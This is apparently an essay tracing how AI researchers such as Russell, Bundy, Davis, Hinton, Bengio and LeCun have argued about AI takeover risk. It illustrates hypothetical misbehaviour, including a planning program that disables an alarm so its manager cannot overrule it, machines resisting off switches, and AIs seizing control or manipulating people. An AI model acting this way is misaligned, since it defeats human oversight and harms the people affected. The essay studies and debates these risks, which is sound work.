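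Others did not change their minds. Horvitz later set up a longer-running study at Stanford, whose 2016 report described a race of superhuman robots as probably not even possible. In 2019, Russell objected in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that the report offered no argument for this. He suspected that researchers, out of tribalism, had taken a claim about AI's power as an attack on AI and defended their field by saying it would never succeed.

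### Russell's argument from the standard model

Russell starts from the definition researchers have used for most of AI's history, which measures a machine's intelligence by how well its choices are likely to serve whatever goal it has. People supply the objective, such as a goal to reach, a penalty to minimise or a reward to maximise, and the machine works out what to do. Russell calls this the standard model. It covers route planners, chess programs and reinforcement learning, and engineers and economists use much the same idea.

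In chess the objective is complete, since nothing matters except winning. Outside games, nobody can write down everything people care about. The machine's objective gives no weight to whatever its designers leave out, so the machine will sacrifice any amount of it for a tiny gain in what they included. A more capable machine finds more ways to do this. Russell put this in mathematical terms in 2014, writing that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values.

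Suppose a factory uses a planning program to find the cheapest way to get rid of a tank of waste. The program counts the factory's spending but not damage to the river, which local people would put at £500.

| Plan | Cost the planner counts | Damage it leaves out | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck the waste to a treatment works | £100 | £0 | £100 |
| Treat it on site | £80 | £0 | £80 |
| Pipe it into the river | £20 | £500 | £520 |

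A weak planner that can find only the first two plans treats the waste on site, which is also the best choice for everyone else. A stronger planner finds and chooses the pipe, which lowers the cost it measures from £80 to £20 but raises the full cost from £80 to £520. The better search caused this harm, not a malfunction. The manager can add the river to the cost function, but an even stronger planner may then find an old well that nobody thought to mention.

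This example involves only pollution so far, but the danger grows when the planner can also predict what people will do. Say there is a 50 percent chance that an alarm alerts the manager in time, and the manager orders on-site treatment instead. The planner's expected cost for the pipe is then 0.5 × £20 + 0.5 × £80 = £50. If disabling the alarm costs £10, the pipe costs £30 in total, so the planner disables the alarm to reduce its expected cost, without any desire for power or hostility towards the manager. Russell expects far more capable machines to take similar "preemptive steps", on a scale that could make people lose control altogether. Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and Russell thinks fixed, misaligned objectives would be the cause.

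Russell made the same argument in reply to Brooks's 2017 essay. A program might well understand the trouble it was causing, but its objective did not account for that trouble, so it would have no reason to avoid it.

Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence about it. Suppose the planner assigns a 20 percent chance that people mind about the river. Piping the waste without asking now has an expected cost of £20 + 0.2 × £500 = £120, which is more than the £80 cost of treating it on site. If the planner asks first, it pipes the waste for £20 when the answer is "go ahead" and treats it for £80 otherwise, for an average of 0.8 × £20 + 0.2 × £80 = £32. Asking is worthwhile as long as it costs less than £48. The off-switch analysis he wrote with Dragan uses the same reasoning.

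How well the remedy works depends on the machine's initial beliefs. If the planner gives just a 1 percent chance that people mind, piping without asking has an expected cost of £25 and asking saves only £4.40. If it gives a zero chance, it never asks. Russell says the proofs require assumptions about the machine's prior. Among other problems, he notes that people's behaviour is a poor guide to their wishes, so a machine that assumed chess players were perfectly rational would conclude that the loser had wanted to lose. He is also pessimistic about enforcement, because a malicious person could leave out the safeguards, and society has a poor record of controlling malware.

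The argument is strong for a machine that relentlessly optimises a fixed objective. The factory planner is such a machine, because a programmer wrote its cost function and it only compares costs. Russell has more difficulty showing that future systems will be like this, especially systems that learn their behaviour from examples.

### Bundy's case against stupid machines

Bundy agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle, but he had lived through too many cycles of hype to expect the latest one to deliver it. He also thought that there are many kinds of intelligence, and that AI was advancing in some of them without becoming much like any animal. Talk of machines overtaking people, in his view, wrongly assumed a single scale of intelligence on which AI was climbing past one species after another.

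He gave four examples of machines that were superb in one area and useless outside it. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but couldn't move the pieces. Boss, a self-driving car from Carnegie Mellon and General Motors, won a DARPA race in 2007 but could only drive. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and AlphaGo beat a Go champion in 2016. Engineers could adapt the methods to new areas, but every adaptation was narrow too. He expected a "zoo" of specialised machines, just as people who understood how birds fly built aeroplanes and helicopters because these were cheaper and good enough.

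Bundy thought the danger began when people saw a machine win at Go and assumed it must be clever in other ways, the mistake Brooks described as confusing performance with competence. A diagnostic program may recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it has no information about, and a driverless car may crash in a situation its designers did not anticipate. Bundy drew a more practical lesson than Brooks did, that AI systems should contain a model of their own limits so that they can warn users when a task falls outside them.

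He argued that such machines threaten individuals rather than humanity, unless somebody connects them to weapons of mass destruction. The United States came close to doing this with the Strategic Defense Initiative of 1983, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. The system would have had only seconds to react, too little time for a human to approve its response. Bundy was among the computer scientists who warned that a false alarm would probably start the war the system was meant to prevent. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, but people had been there to stop the retaliation. British defence scientists working on the project admitted to Bundy's group, when they met, that they agreed with the warning.

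This example shows that a stupid machine could cause an existential catastrophe, although it would not be a takeover, because nothing would be in control afterwards. Bundy's warning is therefore compatible with Russell's. Where Bundy and Russell disagree is whether machines will stay narrow.

Russell also rejects the single scale of intelligence. He notes that a search engine remembers well but can't plan, while the reverse is true of a chess program. He infers from this that by the time machines are competent in every area, they will be far ahead of people in many. When the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that "smarter than humans" was a meaningless phrase, Russell pointed to chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memories than people. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, but that has not protected chimpanzees from humans.

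Bundy predicted that AI systems would stay narrow, but one language model can now discuss a diagnosis, write a program and explain a chess opening. His warning about misplaced trust has held up much better. People are even more likely to overtrust a fluent model than a champion Go program, because the model's wrong answers sound like its right ones.

### McDermott and Walsh on the intelligence explosion

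Fears of takeover often involve an intelligence explosion, because people would have little time to correct a machine that improved suddenly. The philosopher David Chalmers defended the idea in a 2010 article, and Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, was one of his sharpest critics.

McDermott objected that improvements could continue for ever and still approach a limit. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who later surveyed experts on the arrival of human-level AI, gave a numerical example of a similar problem in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016). If each generation of machine improves by half as much as the one before, intelligence never exceeds double its starting level. Starting from 1, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which gets ever closer to 2. Walsh thought most AI systems had behaved roughly like this, with easy gains at first and great difficulty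 afterwards.

Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, replied that his argument had specified a minimum size for each improvement, so the total could not level off. This keeps the argument valid but leaves open whether such a minimum exists. Chalmers thought the answer depended on whether a gain in a machine's intelligence leads to an equal gain in the machines it can design, and he admitted that he had no knockdown argument.

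McDermott also made a mathematical objection. Chalmers had relied on "extendible methods", meaning ways of building AI that engineers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, argued that no such methods exist unless P = NP, which would mean that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly. Most computer scientists think this is false. But McDermott's definition required the improved programs to solve ever larger versions of notoriously hard problems in a reasonable time. Two defenders of the intelligence explosion idea replied that a program could vastly outperform people without doing this, and McDermott agreed when he saw their reply. Walsh's point that no computer can solve undecidable problems has the same weakness, because people can't solve them either.

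Walsh's better argument, which he thought one of his strongest, was that getting better at a task does not make a system better at improving itself. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but human researchers, not speech recognisers, had done the difficult work of improving deep learning. Similarly, most people find it easier to learn a new skill than to get better at learning in general. The argument was a fair account of AI in 2016. It is less convincing now that engineers use language models to write much of the code for new AI systems, although this doesn't mean the gains will compound.

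He also doubted that faster hardware would be enough, because a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) counters that a machine might also represent problems better, as well as think faster. Chalmers thought speed could matter a great deal even without better methods. He imagined a being that did in one second what hundreds of scientists on the Manhattan Project had done in five years.

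Walsh still expected superhuman machines in 30 or 40 years, but thought people might have to program much of their intelligence "painfully" themselves. Yampolskiy, in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), compared Walsh's six arguments with his own and reached similar conclusions, except that he thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not. Slower progress would give people more time to notice and fix problems, which would make a successful takeover less likely. But Russell's argument would still hold, because the factory planner does more damage as it gets better at planning, whether it improves itself overnight or engineers spend 40 years improving it.

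### Davis on power, ethics and off switches

Ernest Davis of New York University, a specialist in common-sense reasoning, reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* soon after it appeared. He praised its survey of possible routes to superintelligence but criticized most of the rest. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) argued that Bostrom too readily assumed that greater intelligence brings greater power. He noted that the modest increase in brain size that produced humans brought enormous power, but the much larger increases before it did not. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might compare to people as people compare to mice. Davis asked what would follow if the difference were more like that between an elephant and a mouse.

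MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from a research institute that worries about takeover, objected that Davis had exaggerated Bostrom's claims. Bostrom never said, for example, that intelligence could be infinite or make a machine omnipotent. That objection is fair, but the elephant example still raises a good question. A system doesn't need to be omnipotent to take over, but it does need some way to turn its intelligence into control over factories, armies or people.

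Davis's most original claim was that ethics is one of the easier problems in AI. He argued that a machine able to manipulate people would need to understand what they consider moral, and he saw no reason why making it behave morally would then be technically difficult. He suggested choosing admirable dead people, whose biographies the machine would have read, and instructing it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The people had to be dead so that the machine could not manipulate their opinions. The instruction set only a minimum standard, but it would rule out enslaving or exterminating humanity.

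Language models have since shown that Davis was largely right about understanding. They learned to predict fairly well what people would disapprove of, mostly by reading, as he imagined. Getting a system to act reliably on that knowledge in every situation has been harder. Russell's approach does not involve writing a moral code either. He said in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that nobody he knew in alignment believed in "a single universal set of human 'values'" to put into a machine.

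As a further precaution, Davis proposed running power grids and nuclear weapons on conventional, well-understood programs. He also proposed that every robot contain an off switch it can't reach, such as a device that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade when it receives a signal. Russell said that "we can always just switch it off" was perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. He answered that a superintelligent machine would already have thought of this, and compared the idea to beating AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares".

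The analogy is a little unfair to Davis, whose switch is physically out of the machine's reach. It works better for software that can copy itself to other computers, or for a machine that can persuade people not to send the signal. Davis accepted that something could always go wrong, or that somebody foolish or malicious could build a machine that controlled its own switch. Although he thought rules that would stop AI research "far short of human intelligence" would not affect any work in the foreseeable future, he had no objection to them, and few of the people who warned of takeover in 2014 went that far.

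### One history, two lessons

Many of these researchers had watched expert systems become popular and then fall out of favour. These programs captured a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules, and companies spent heavily on them in the 1980s. One of the most admired was MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. John McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that if a doctor reported cholera bacteria in a patient's gut, MYCIN would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but without treatment for the diarrhoea, which any doctor would know to give, the patient would probably die of the disease long before finishing the course.

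Bundy's lesson fits this case. The program was operating outside its expertise and could not detect this, so it needed a doctor to supervise it and a warning label. Researchers on common-sense projects such as Cyc tried to fill such gaps but always found another. McDermott was a leading advocate of writing common sense down in logic until 1987, when he published a critique of the whole approach. In 2015 Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus reviewed the field's progress, and Bundy cited their finding that many problems remained intractable. People who had spent their careers on this work had good reason to doubt that a machine would soon acquire general intelligence, let alone multiply it.

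Russell could instead read the cholera case as one in which MYCIN followed its rules for eliminating the bacteria, but those rules left out what the doctor and patient wanted. He argues that in the 1980s researchers accepted that a program must act under uncertainty about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, and adopted probability theory to handle it. But they still assumed that the objective was perfectly known, even in medicine, where patients, families, doctors, insurers and hospitals may all want different things.

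The two readings differ on whether more knowledge makes a machine safer. It does if the problem is ignorance, but if the problem is the objective, more knowledge makes the machine better at pursuing the wrong thing. A program with complete medical knowledge whose only objective was to kill bacteria might choose a dose that also killed the patient.

### Reactions to language models

Language models undermined a belief that both sides had shared, by learning a great deal of common sense from text without anyone writing it down as rules. Russell had not expected this in early 2022, when he called the language understanding of existing systems brittle and "often parrot-like". He thought it was too optimistic to expect more data and computing power to be enough. He predicted that the field would return to logic and probability within a decade, but so far it has mostly moved further away from them.

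Russell's concern had never depended on a short timeline, so he could be wrong about the technology and still keep his argument. In 2023 he signed both an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models and the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. In October 2025 he backed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely. But language models complicated his account, because their designers never write down an objective such as "minimise the cost of waste disposal". He suggested in 2023 that models trained to imitate people might pick up human goals, and complained that even their makers didn't know whether this had happened.

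Douglas Hofstadter of Indiana University changed his mind more dramatically. He had spent decades writing programs that made analogies, which he considered the core of thought. He was also a well-known sceptic of mainstream AI. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was clueless. He and a colleague had asked it when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and it had given a date.

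A year later, after GPT-4, he said in a podcast interview that some of his deepest beliefs were collapsing. He had always thought machines might in principle match people, but had assumed this was too far off to worry about. Now he feared that AI would soon be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. He thought it conceivable, though not certain, that such systems would destroy humanity. He didn't explain how that might happen, so his change of mind is mostly evidence about timing, but it is still striking because the models had succeeded by a method he had expected to fail. He still disliked their writing, and that July he published a harsh critique in The Atlantic of an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice.

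Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who wrote her doctorate on analogy-making under Hofstadter, disagreed with Russell. She argued in the New York Times in 2019 that a machine intelligent enough to outwit humanity would hardly lack the common sense to understand what people meant by their instructions. In June 2023 she argued against the proposition that AI poses an existential threat in a public debate in Toronto.

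Her main evidence comes from puzzles designed to separate understanding from pattern-matching. In 2024 she and Martha Lewis gave language models analogy problems with strings of letters, then repeated them with the alphabet in a scrambled order. People did about as well as before, but the models' scores dropped sharply. In 2025 Mitchell and other colleagues tested newer models on visual puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside" and "above". Some matched human accuracy when given the puzzles as text. But when the researchers asked for the rule behind each answer, the models gave a superficial shortcut that happened to work, instead of the intended concept, more often than people did.

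These experiments are a good reason to distrust a model in unfamiliar conditions. They support Bundy's warning more than they weaken Russell's, because Russell's argument is about machines that reach their goals by shortcuts nobody intended.

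## Deep learning researchers: from dismissal to open disagreement

The language models that shook Hofstadter's beliefs came out of deep learning, but they surprised many people in that field too. During the 2010s, several of its best-known researchers dismissed AI takeover in much the same terms as Rodney Brooks. Then in 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio said they had been wrong about how close the danger was. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. LeCun saw the same models and kept his old view, and his disagreement with Hinton and Bengio is one of the sharpest public disputes about takeover.

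### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had sat on the AAAI's 2009 panel, taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In February 2015 he said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars", a comparison that people still repeat.

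Splinter's *The case against killer robots* gives Ng's reasoning. He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that this was too far off for him to know where to start. He compared it to the possibility that pollution could be killing colonists on Mars in a few hundred years. If asked how he could fail to care about those deaths, he would reply that nobody can do anything productive about the problem today.

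Ng based the long timeline on machine translation. Systems that translated English into Chinese had been trained on almost all the text that exists in both languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. They still translated much worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He concluded that the human brain must learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

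His observation is still correct, since a child learns to talk from far less language than any model needs. But it shows only that machines learn inefficiently. An inefficient learner can overtake people if engineers give it enough data and computing power, which is roughly what happened with translation.

Ng came close to seeing how this might happen. In *Andrew Ng Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, an answer he wrote while at Baidu, he said that nearly all the economic value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which people label every example, so the supply of labelled data limited progress. He was excited about methods that could learn from unlabelled data, which is far more plentiful, but said that nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come. If so, he had no good reason to put the danger centuries away. Language models learn mostly by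 predicting the next word of ordinary text, which needs no labels.

The claim that nobody could usefully work on the problem was also doubtful. In March 2016 he told a conference that he didn't object to other people forming committees on killer robots but didn't want to sit on one (Fortune, 2016). That same year, Dragan, Russell and their colleagues published their off-switch analysis. The mathematics was modest and dealt with idealised robots, but it showed that researchers could already do some work on the problem, which they could not have done on overcrowding on Mars.

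Ng also spoke out because he thought fear of "evil killer AI" was already leading policymakers to spend resources on an imaginary threat when they should have been preparing for job losses. Policymakers could have had the wrong priorities even if takeover were a real long-term danger.

*Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015) includes similar statements from people in other parts of AI. Michael Littman of Brown University, who works on reinforcement learning, worried about trading programs crashing the economy but called predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic. Eric Horvitz, who had convened the 2009 panel, said he fundamentally didn't think people would lose control. Jeff Hawkins, whose company Numenta based its software on the brain's cortex, said there was no existential threat for the coming decades and people could easily change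 direction if one appeared.

### LeCun before ChatGPT

In early 2016 LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, wrote on Facebook that an AI apocalypse was extremely unlikely and at least a few decades away. He said it would take "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes and ridiculously bad design", like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. He added, half in jest, that if somebody did build a malevolent general AI, others could build a specialised AI solely to destroy it. He said the specialised AI would win if both had equal computing resources, because the malevolent one would have to spend some of its resources on taking over the world.

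Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quoted the post and answered its serious part. Luke Muehlhauser had previously run MIRI, the institute that defended Bostrom against Davis. He pointed out that he and Bostrom had also been saying "decades", so LeCun was presenting a point of agreement as an objection. They also expected machines to harm people incidentally, while pursuing some other goal, rather than out of malevolence.

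LeCun had a better answer to that version of the worry. In Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun*, an interviewer asked him about a hedge fund's trading program that is told to maximise returns, so it buys a large stock of food and then destroys the rest of the world's supply. LeCun replied that most companies also only maximise profit, and that laws stop them from wrecking the economy. He expected the same to work for AI. He said making AI reliable would take time, just as it took time to learn how to build aeroplanes that don't crash.

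This reply is about the third factor in a takeover estimate, the opposition a system would meet. Laws restrain companies because officials can find out what a company has done and punish the people who run it. It is much less clear that they could do the same to a machine that hides its actions. The aeroplane comparison is limited in a similar way, because engineers made flying safe by studying crashes, and a successful takeover would leave nobody in a position to study it. LeCun implies in answer that many small failures would come first.

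LeCun was consistent about timing. In 2017 he said that researchers were still decades away from machines as intelligent as people (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*). In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), he added that AI never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct. Russell and others disputed this claim with him online.

### Hinton, Bengio and the early exceptions

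In the 2010s, Hinton was pessimistic about AI even though he thought human-level AI was decades away. In 2015 he gave the keynote speech at a Royal Society meeting on machine learning and talked with Bostrom afterwards. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports that Hinton expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070". But he also placed himself "in the camp that is hopeless", and said he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research anyway, Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

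The reporter then asked Hinton whether people could control such an AI. He compared this to a child controlling its parents. Biology lets a baby control its mother to some extent, he said, but less intelligent things do not generally have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Hinton was therefore already pessimistic about control eight years before he became famous for that view, but he did not sound an alarm because he thought such an AI was still far off.

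Bengio has described his earlier view only in retrospect, recalling that he thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away". Shane Legg, who co-founded the London company DeepMind in 2010, supported this account in 2023 when he told TIME that both Hinton and Bengio had thought his own forecast "pretty crazy".

Legg was the clearest early exception. In 2011 he gave a 10 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. He called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely badly built AI was to cause human extinction, he put the chance within about a year of human-level AI at maybe 5 percent, maybe 50, and doubted that anyone had a good estimate. He wanted much more funding for the problem but thought serious study of it would remain on the fringe until researchers expected human-level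 AI within their lifetimes.

Legg told TIME that he arrived at the 2028 date around the turn of the century, after reading a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil, like Moravec, extrapolated the growth of computing power, so Legg's forecast predated the success of deep learning and didn't depend on it. At the end of 2011 he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning one system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. Nobody had built one by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm, came fairly close in 2022.

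Legg asked job applicants at DeepMind what they thought about the arrival of human-level AI and its risks, to see how comfortable they were with an idea that many found "completely bonkers". His co-founder Demis Hassabis made an ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google. Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, told The New Yorker that there was a 25 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030 and a 10 percent chance that it would never come.

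Sceptical forecasts were already failing by then. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that describing the content of a picture would be among the most intellectually challenging tasks for a machine and would need at least another twenty years of basic research. A month later Google announced a network that produced captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the network was only making automatic associations and didn't understand what it saw. He added that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he was wrong. Brooks used similar captions in 2017 to warn against mistaking performance for competence, and he never made a concession like Poggio's.

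### Hinton's change of mind

In May 2023 Hinton left Google, partly because of his age, and began warning about AI in public. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* quotes an interview in which he said he had believed machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer thought so. According to the University of Toronto, where he is an emeritus professor, he changed his mind because language models such as ChatGPT were improving rapidly and because digital systems can copy themselves and share what they learn.

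Language models persuaded Hinton that the procedure used to train them, which his own research had helped to establish, might be better than whatever the brain uses to learn. He argued that they have far fewer connections than a human brain, yet know perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person. Ng had drawn the opposite conclusion from machine translation in 2015. Both observations are sound. People need much less data to learn a skill, but models store much more knowledge in each connection. Which matters more depends on how much data is available, and for language there was a great deal.

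Identical copies of a neural network can share what they learn. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Suppose engineers train one copy on medical textbooks and another on law reports. For each copy, the computers calculate how the weights should change to predict its own texts better. They then average the two sets of changes and apply the result to both copies. The copies remain identical, and each has now learned something about both medicine and law. Hinton (2023) explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* that the same method works for thousands of copies and datasets.

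People can't share knowledge by copying connection strengths, because no two brains have the same wiring and one person's strengths would be useless in another's head. A teacher can only say things and hope that the pupil learns to produce similar answers. Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal" because the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. The weights of a digital network can run on another machine when the first one breaks.

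Bengio, who found this argument persuasive, says speech conveys information at 39 bits per second. A hypothetical network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each holds 16 trillion bits. Sending them at the speed of speech would take about 13,000 years, while sending them over a link that carries 100 billion bits per second would take 160 seconds. The comparison overstates the gap a little because people share conclusions and not the entire contents of their brains, but no reasonable correction would close it.

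Hinton overstated one part of this. At a May 2023 conference described in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he said that "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it". That is true of copies in training, but the weights of most chatbots stay fixed while people use them, so a copy that picks up a fact in one conversation doesn't pass it on to the rest.

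Sharing also explains only how machines might become very capable, the first factor in a takeover estimate. For the second factor, Hinton relied on the argument from instrumental incentives. He expected that someone would eventually let these systems set their own subgoals, and that they would quickly find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal". For the third, he thought the systems would learn from novels and Machiavelli how to manipulate people, and could get them to take actions the systems couldn't take themselves.

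These last two arguments were old, and Hinton called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks" in an interview with The New Yorker. He offered no solution. He thought stopping AI development might be rational but was unlikely because companies and countries were competing. His one hopeful remark was that a takeover would be equally bad for everyone, so rival countries had a reason to cooperate on preventing it.

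### Bengio on why he had not worried

In August 2023, shortly after a BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work, words he denied using, Bengio explained more fully what he did feel. He wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had known the arguments for years. He had read Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* before publication and understood the case about misaligned machines, but he still believed AI research was on a good course. He supported rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but loss of control seemed to him a question for the distant future.

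He gives several reasons for setting it aside. He thought human-level AI was probably so far off that it would work quite differently from existing systems, so he saw little point in designing safety measures for it. He also expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before then. And the systems in his own laboratory were "so incompetent relative to humans that it was difficult to feel a threat".

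People usually give that last reason to explain why roboticists are sceptical. Bengio worked on neural networks rather than robots, so if he remembers correctly, any researcher whose systems work badly enough can be reassured in the same way.

When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how rarely it failed. He had not expected machines to master language so soon. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better than ChatGPT, although he thought its makers had probably changed nothing fundamental and had mainly used more computing power and better data. This challenged his published view that deliberate reasoning would require ingredients that AI still lacked. He had also spent more than two years on a method that might supply those ingredients. If scale alone had achieved this much, and his method or someone else's could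 supply the rest, human-level AI might be close. He changed his estimate from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

Next he read the research on AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He also worried about misuse. Anyone could cheaply adapt a harmless model for malicious purposes, and AutoGPT, a program released that spring, had shown how easily people could turn a chatbot into an agent that pursued goals on the internet.

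He also gave a psychological explanation for why the arguments had not moved him earlier. Researchers want to believe that they are good people whose work helps others, he wrote, and it hurts to think that they may have contributed to something terrible. They therefore tend to brush such thoughts aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He told TIME that he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust. Thinking about his grandchild, then 20 months old, made it impossible for him to go back to ignoring the possibility.

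Bengio's account of his own thinking is believable, and he had no obvious reason to invent something so unflattering. But we can't use it to decide who is right, because concerned researchers have motives too, such as attention and a sense of importance. Bengio admitted that biases probably still affected his thinking, and asked both sides to be humbler.

He also suggested an explanation for the disagreement that doesn't assume anyone is biased. In 1939, when the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard discussed whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible, Fermi put the chance at about 10 percent. Fermi thought being conservative meant playing down this possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking every precaution. Two AI researchers who both put the risk of takeover at 10 percent could likewise sound far apart if one played it down and the other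 urged precautions.

### LeCun's case for not changing

LeCun reacted to the same models with more scorn than before. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported that in June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". He compared believers to an "apocalyptic cult", and TIME's *Yann LeCun* reports that he considered language models a misdirected fad that would soon reach a dead end. He nevertheless told reporters that AI would undoubtedly surpass human intelligence, but only after many more years of work, according to Digital Trends.

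His technical argument is that language models lack several abilities that even a cat has. They have no model of how the physical world behaves, can't plan by imagining the results of different actions, and have no lasting memory of what happens to them. He often points out that a language model can pass a bar exam, but no robot can clear a dinner table.

He blames the training data. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry roughly 20 million bytes per second, which comes to about 1.15 quadrillion bytes (16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million). In 2024 he estimated that a large language model is trained on around 20 trillion bytes of text, so the child has taken in more than 50 times as much data. One objection is that most of what the eye sends is repetitive, since one second of looking at a wall is much like the next. Children born blind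 also develop normal intelligence without visual data.

He also argued that errors accumulate because these models write one word at a time. If each word has a 0.1 percent chance of sending the answer irretrievably wrong, a 1,000-word answer has about a 37 percent chance (0.999<sup>1000</sup>) of staying right. The calculation resembles the one for a robot with a ten-step job. It assumes that a model can't notice a mistake and go back, which was reasonable for early chatbots but not for later models that check their own work.

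Apart from the mathematics, most of this matches Brooks's position, and Levine made a related point about what text leaves out. LeCun reached the same position after a career building neural networks, so a researcher doesn't need to have worked with robots to hold it. His doubt about existing methods wasn't unusual. Only 27 percent of the respondents in Field's survey agreed that current approaches to machine learning could produce AI that outdoes the best human scientists.

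Brooks thinks the missing abilities may take centuries, but LeCun has been trying to build them. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a system that uses a learned model of the world to predict the results of possible actions. A separate module scores each predicted result, and the system chooses the plan with the best score. Engineers would fix part of the scoring permanently, so that training could not alter it, and could include guardrails there, such as a heavy penalty for any plan that would injure a person. LeCun considers this design safer than a language model because the system could not choose a plan that broke its guardrails, whereas a clever user can often persuade a language model to ignore its instructions.

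But Russell worries most about the design he calls the standard model, in which a machine searches for the plan with the best score on a fixed objective. LeCun therefore rejects the fear of takeover while proposing a design that fits Russell's argument better than language models do. In the earlier factory example, a guardrail could forbid the pipe to the river but not the old well that nobody had mentioned. LeCun would answer that engineers will keep adding guardrails as they discover what they left out, as they did with aeroplanes. That is reasonable as long as the mistakes are small enough to correct.

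LeCun's predictions about language models have been only partly right. The models did not soon reach a dead end, and the agents that alarmed Bengio in 2026 could coordinate cyberattacks, which takes at least some planning. LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better, as Brooks's July 2026 remark about household robots suggests. At the end of 2025, LeCun left Meta, Facebook's parent company, to start a company that develops world models. If it succeeds, he can no longer argue that AI lacks such models, and his confidence will have to rest on the guardrails.

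### The extinction statement and its signatories

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers kept it short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They also wanted worried experts to learn how many others felt the same.

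Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories. LeCun did not sign, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted, and neither did Meta. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the largest models, all signed, publicly agreeing that their products might contribute to human extinction.

The signatories included people from several traditions:

| Field | Signatories |
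|---|---|
| Deep learning | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Ian Goodfellow, Ilya Sutskever |
| Reinforcement learning | Andrew Barto, David Silver |
| Classical AI | Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig |
| Robotics | Anca Dragan |

Russell and Norvig wrote the standard AI textbook, and Barto co-wrote the standard one on reinforcement learning, as The Decoder pointed out. Dragan was on the longer public list, but none of the researchers the organisers singled out as notable was known mainly for robotics. This is only weak evidence that roboticists worry less, because people sign letters when somebody they know asks them to, and an organisation devoted to AI safety would have known more people in machine learning.

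A signature is also weak evidence of what the person believes. The sentence contains no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it without expecting an AI takeover. People could also sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 percent or 50 percent.

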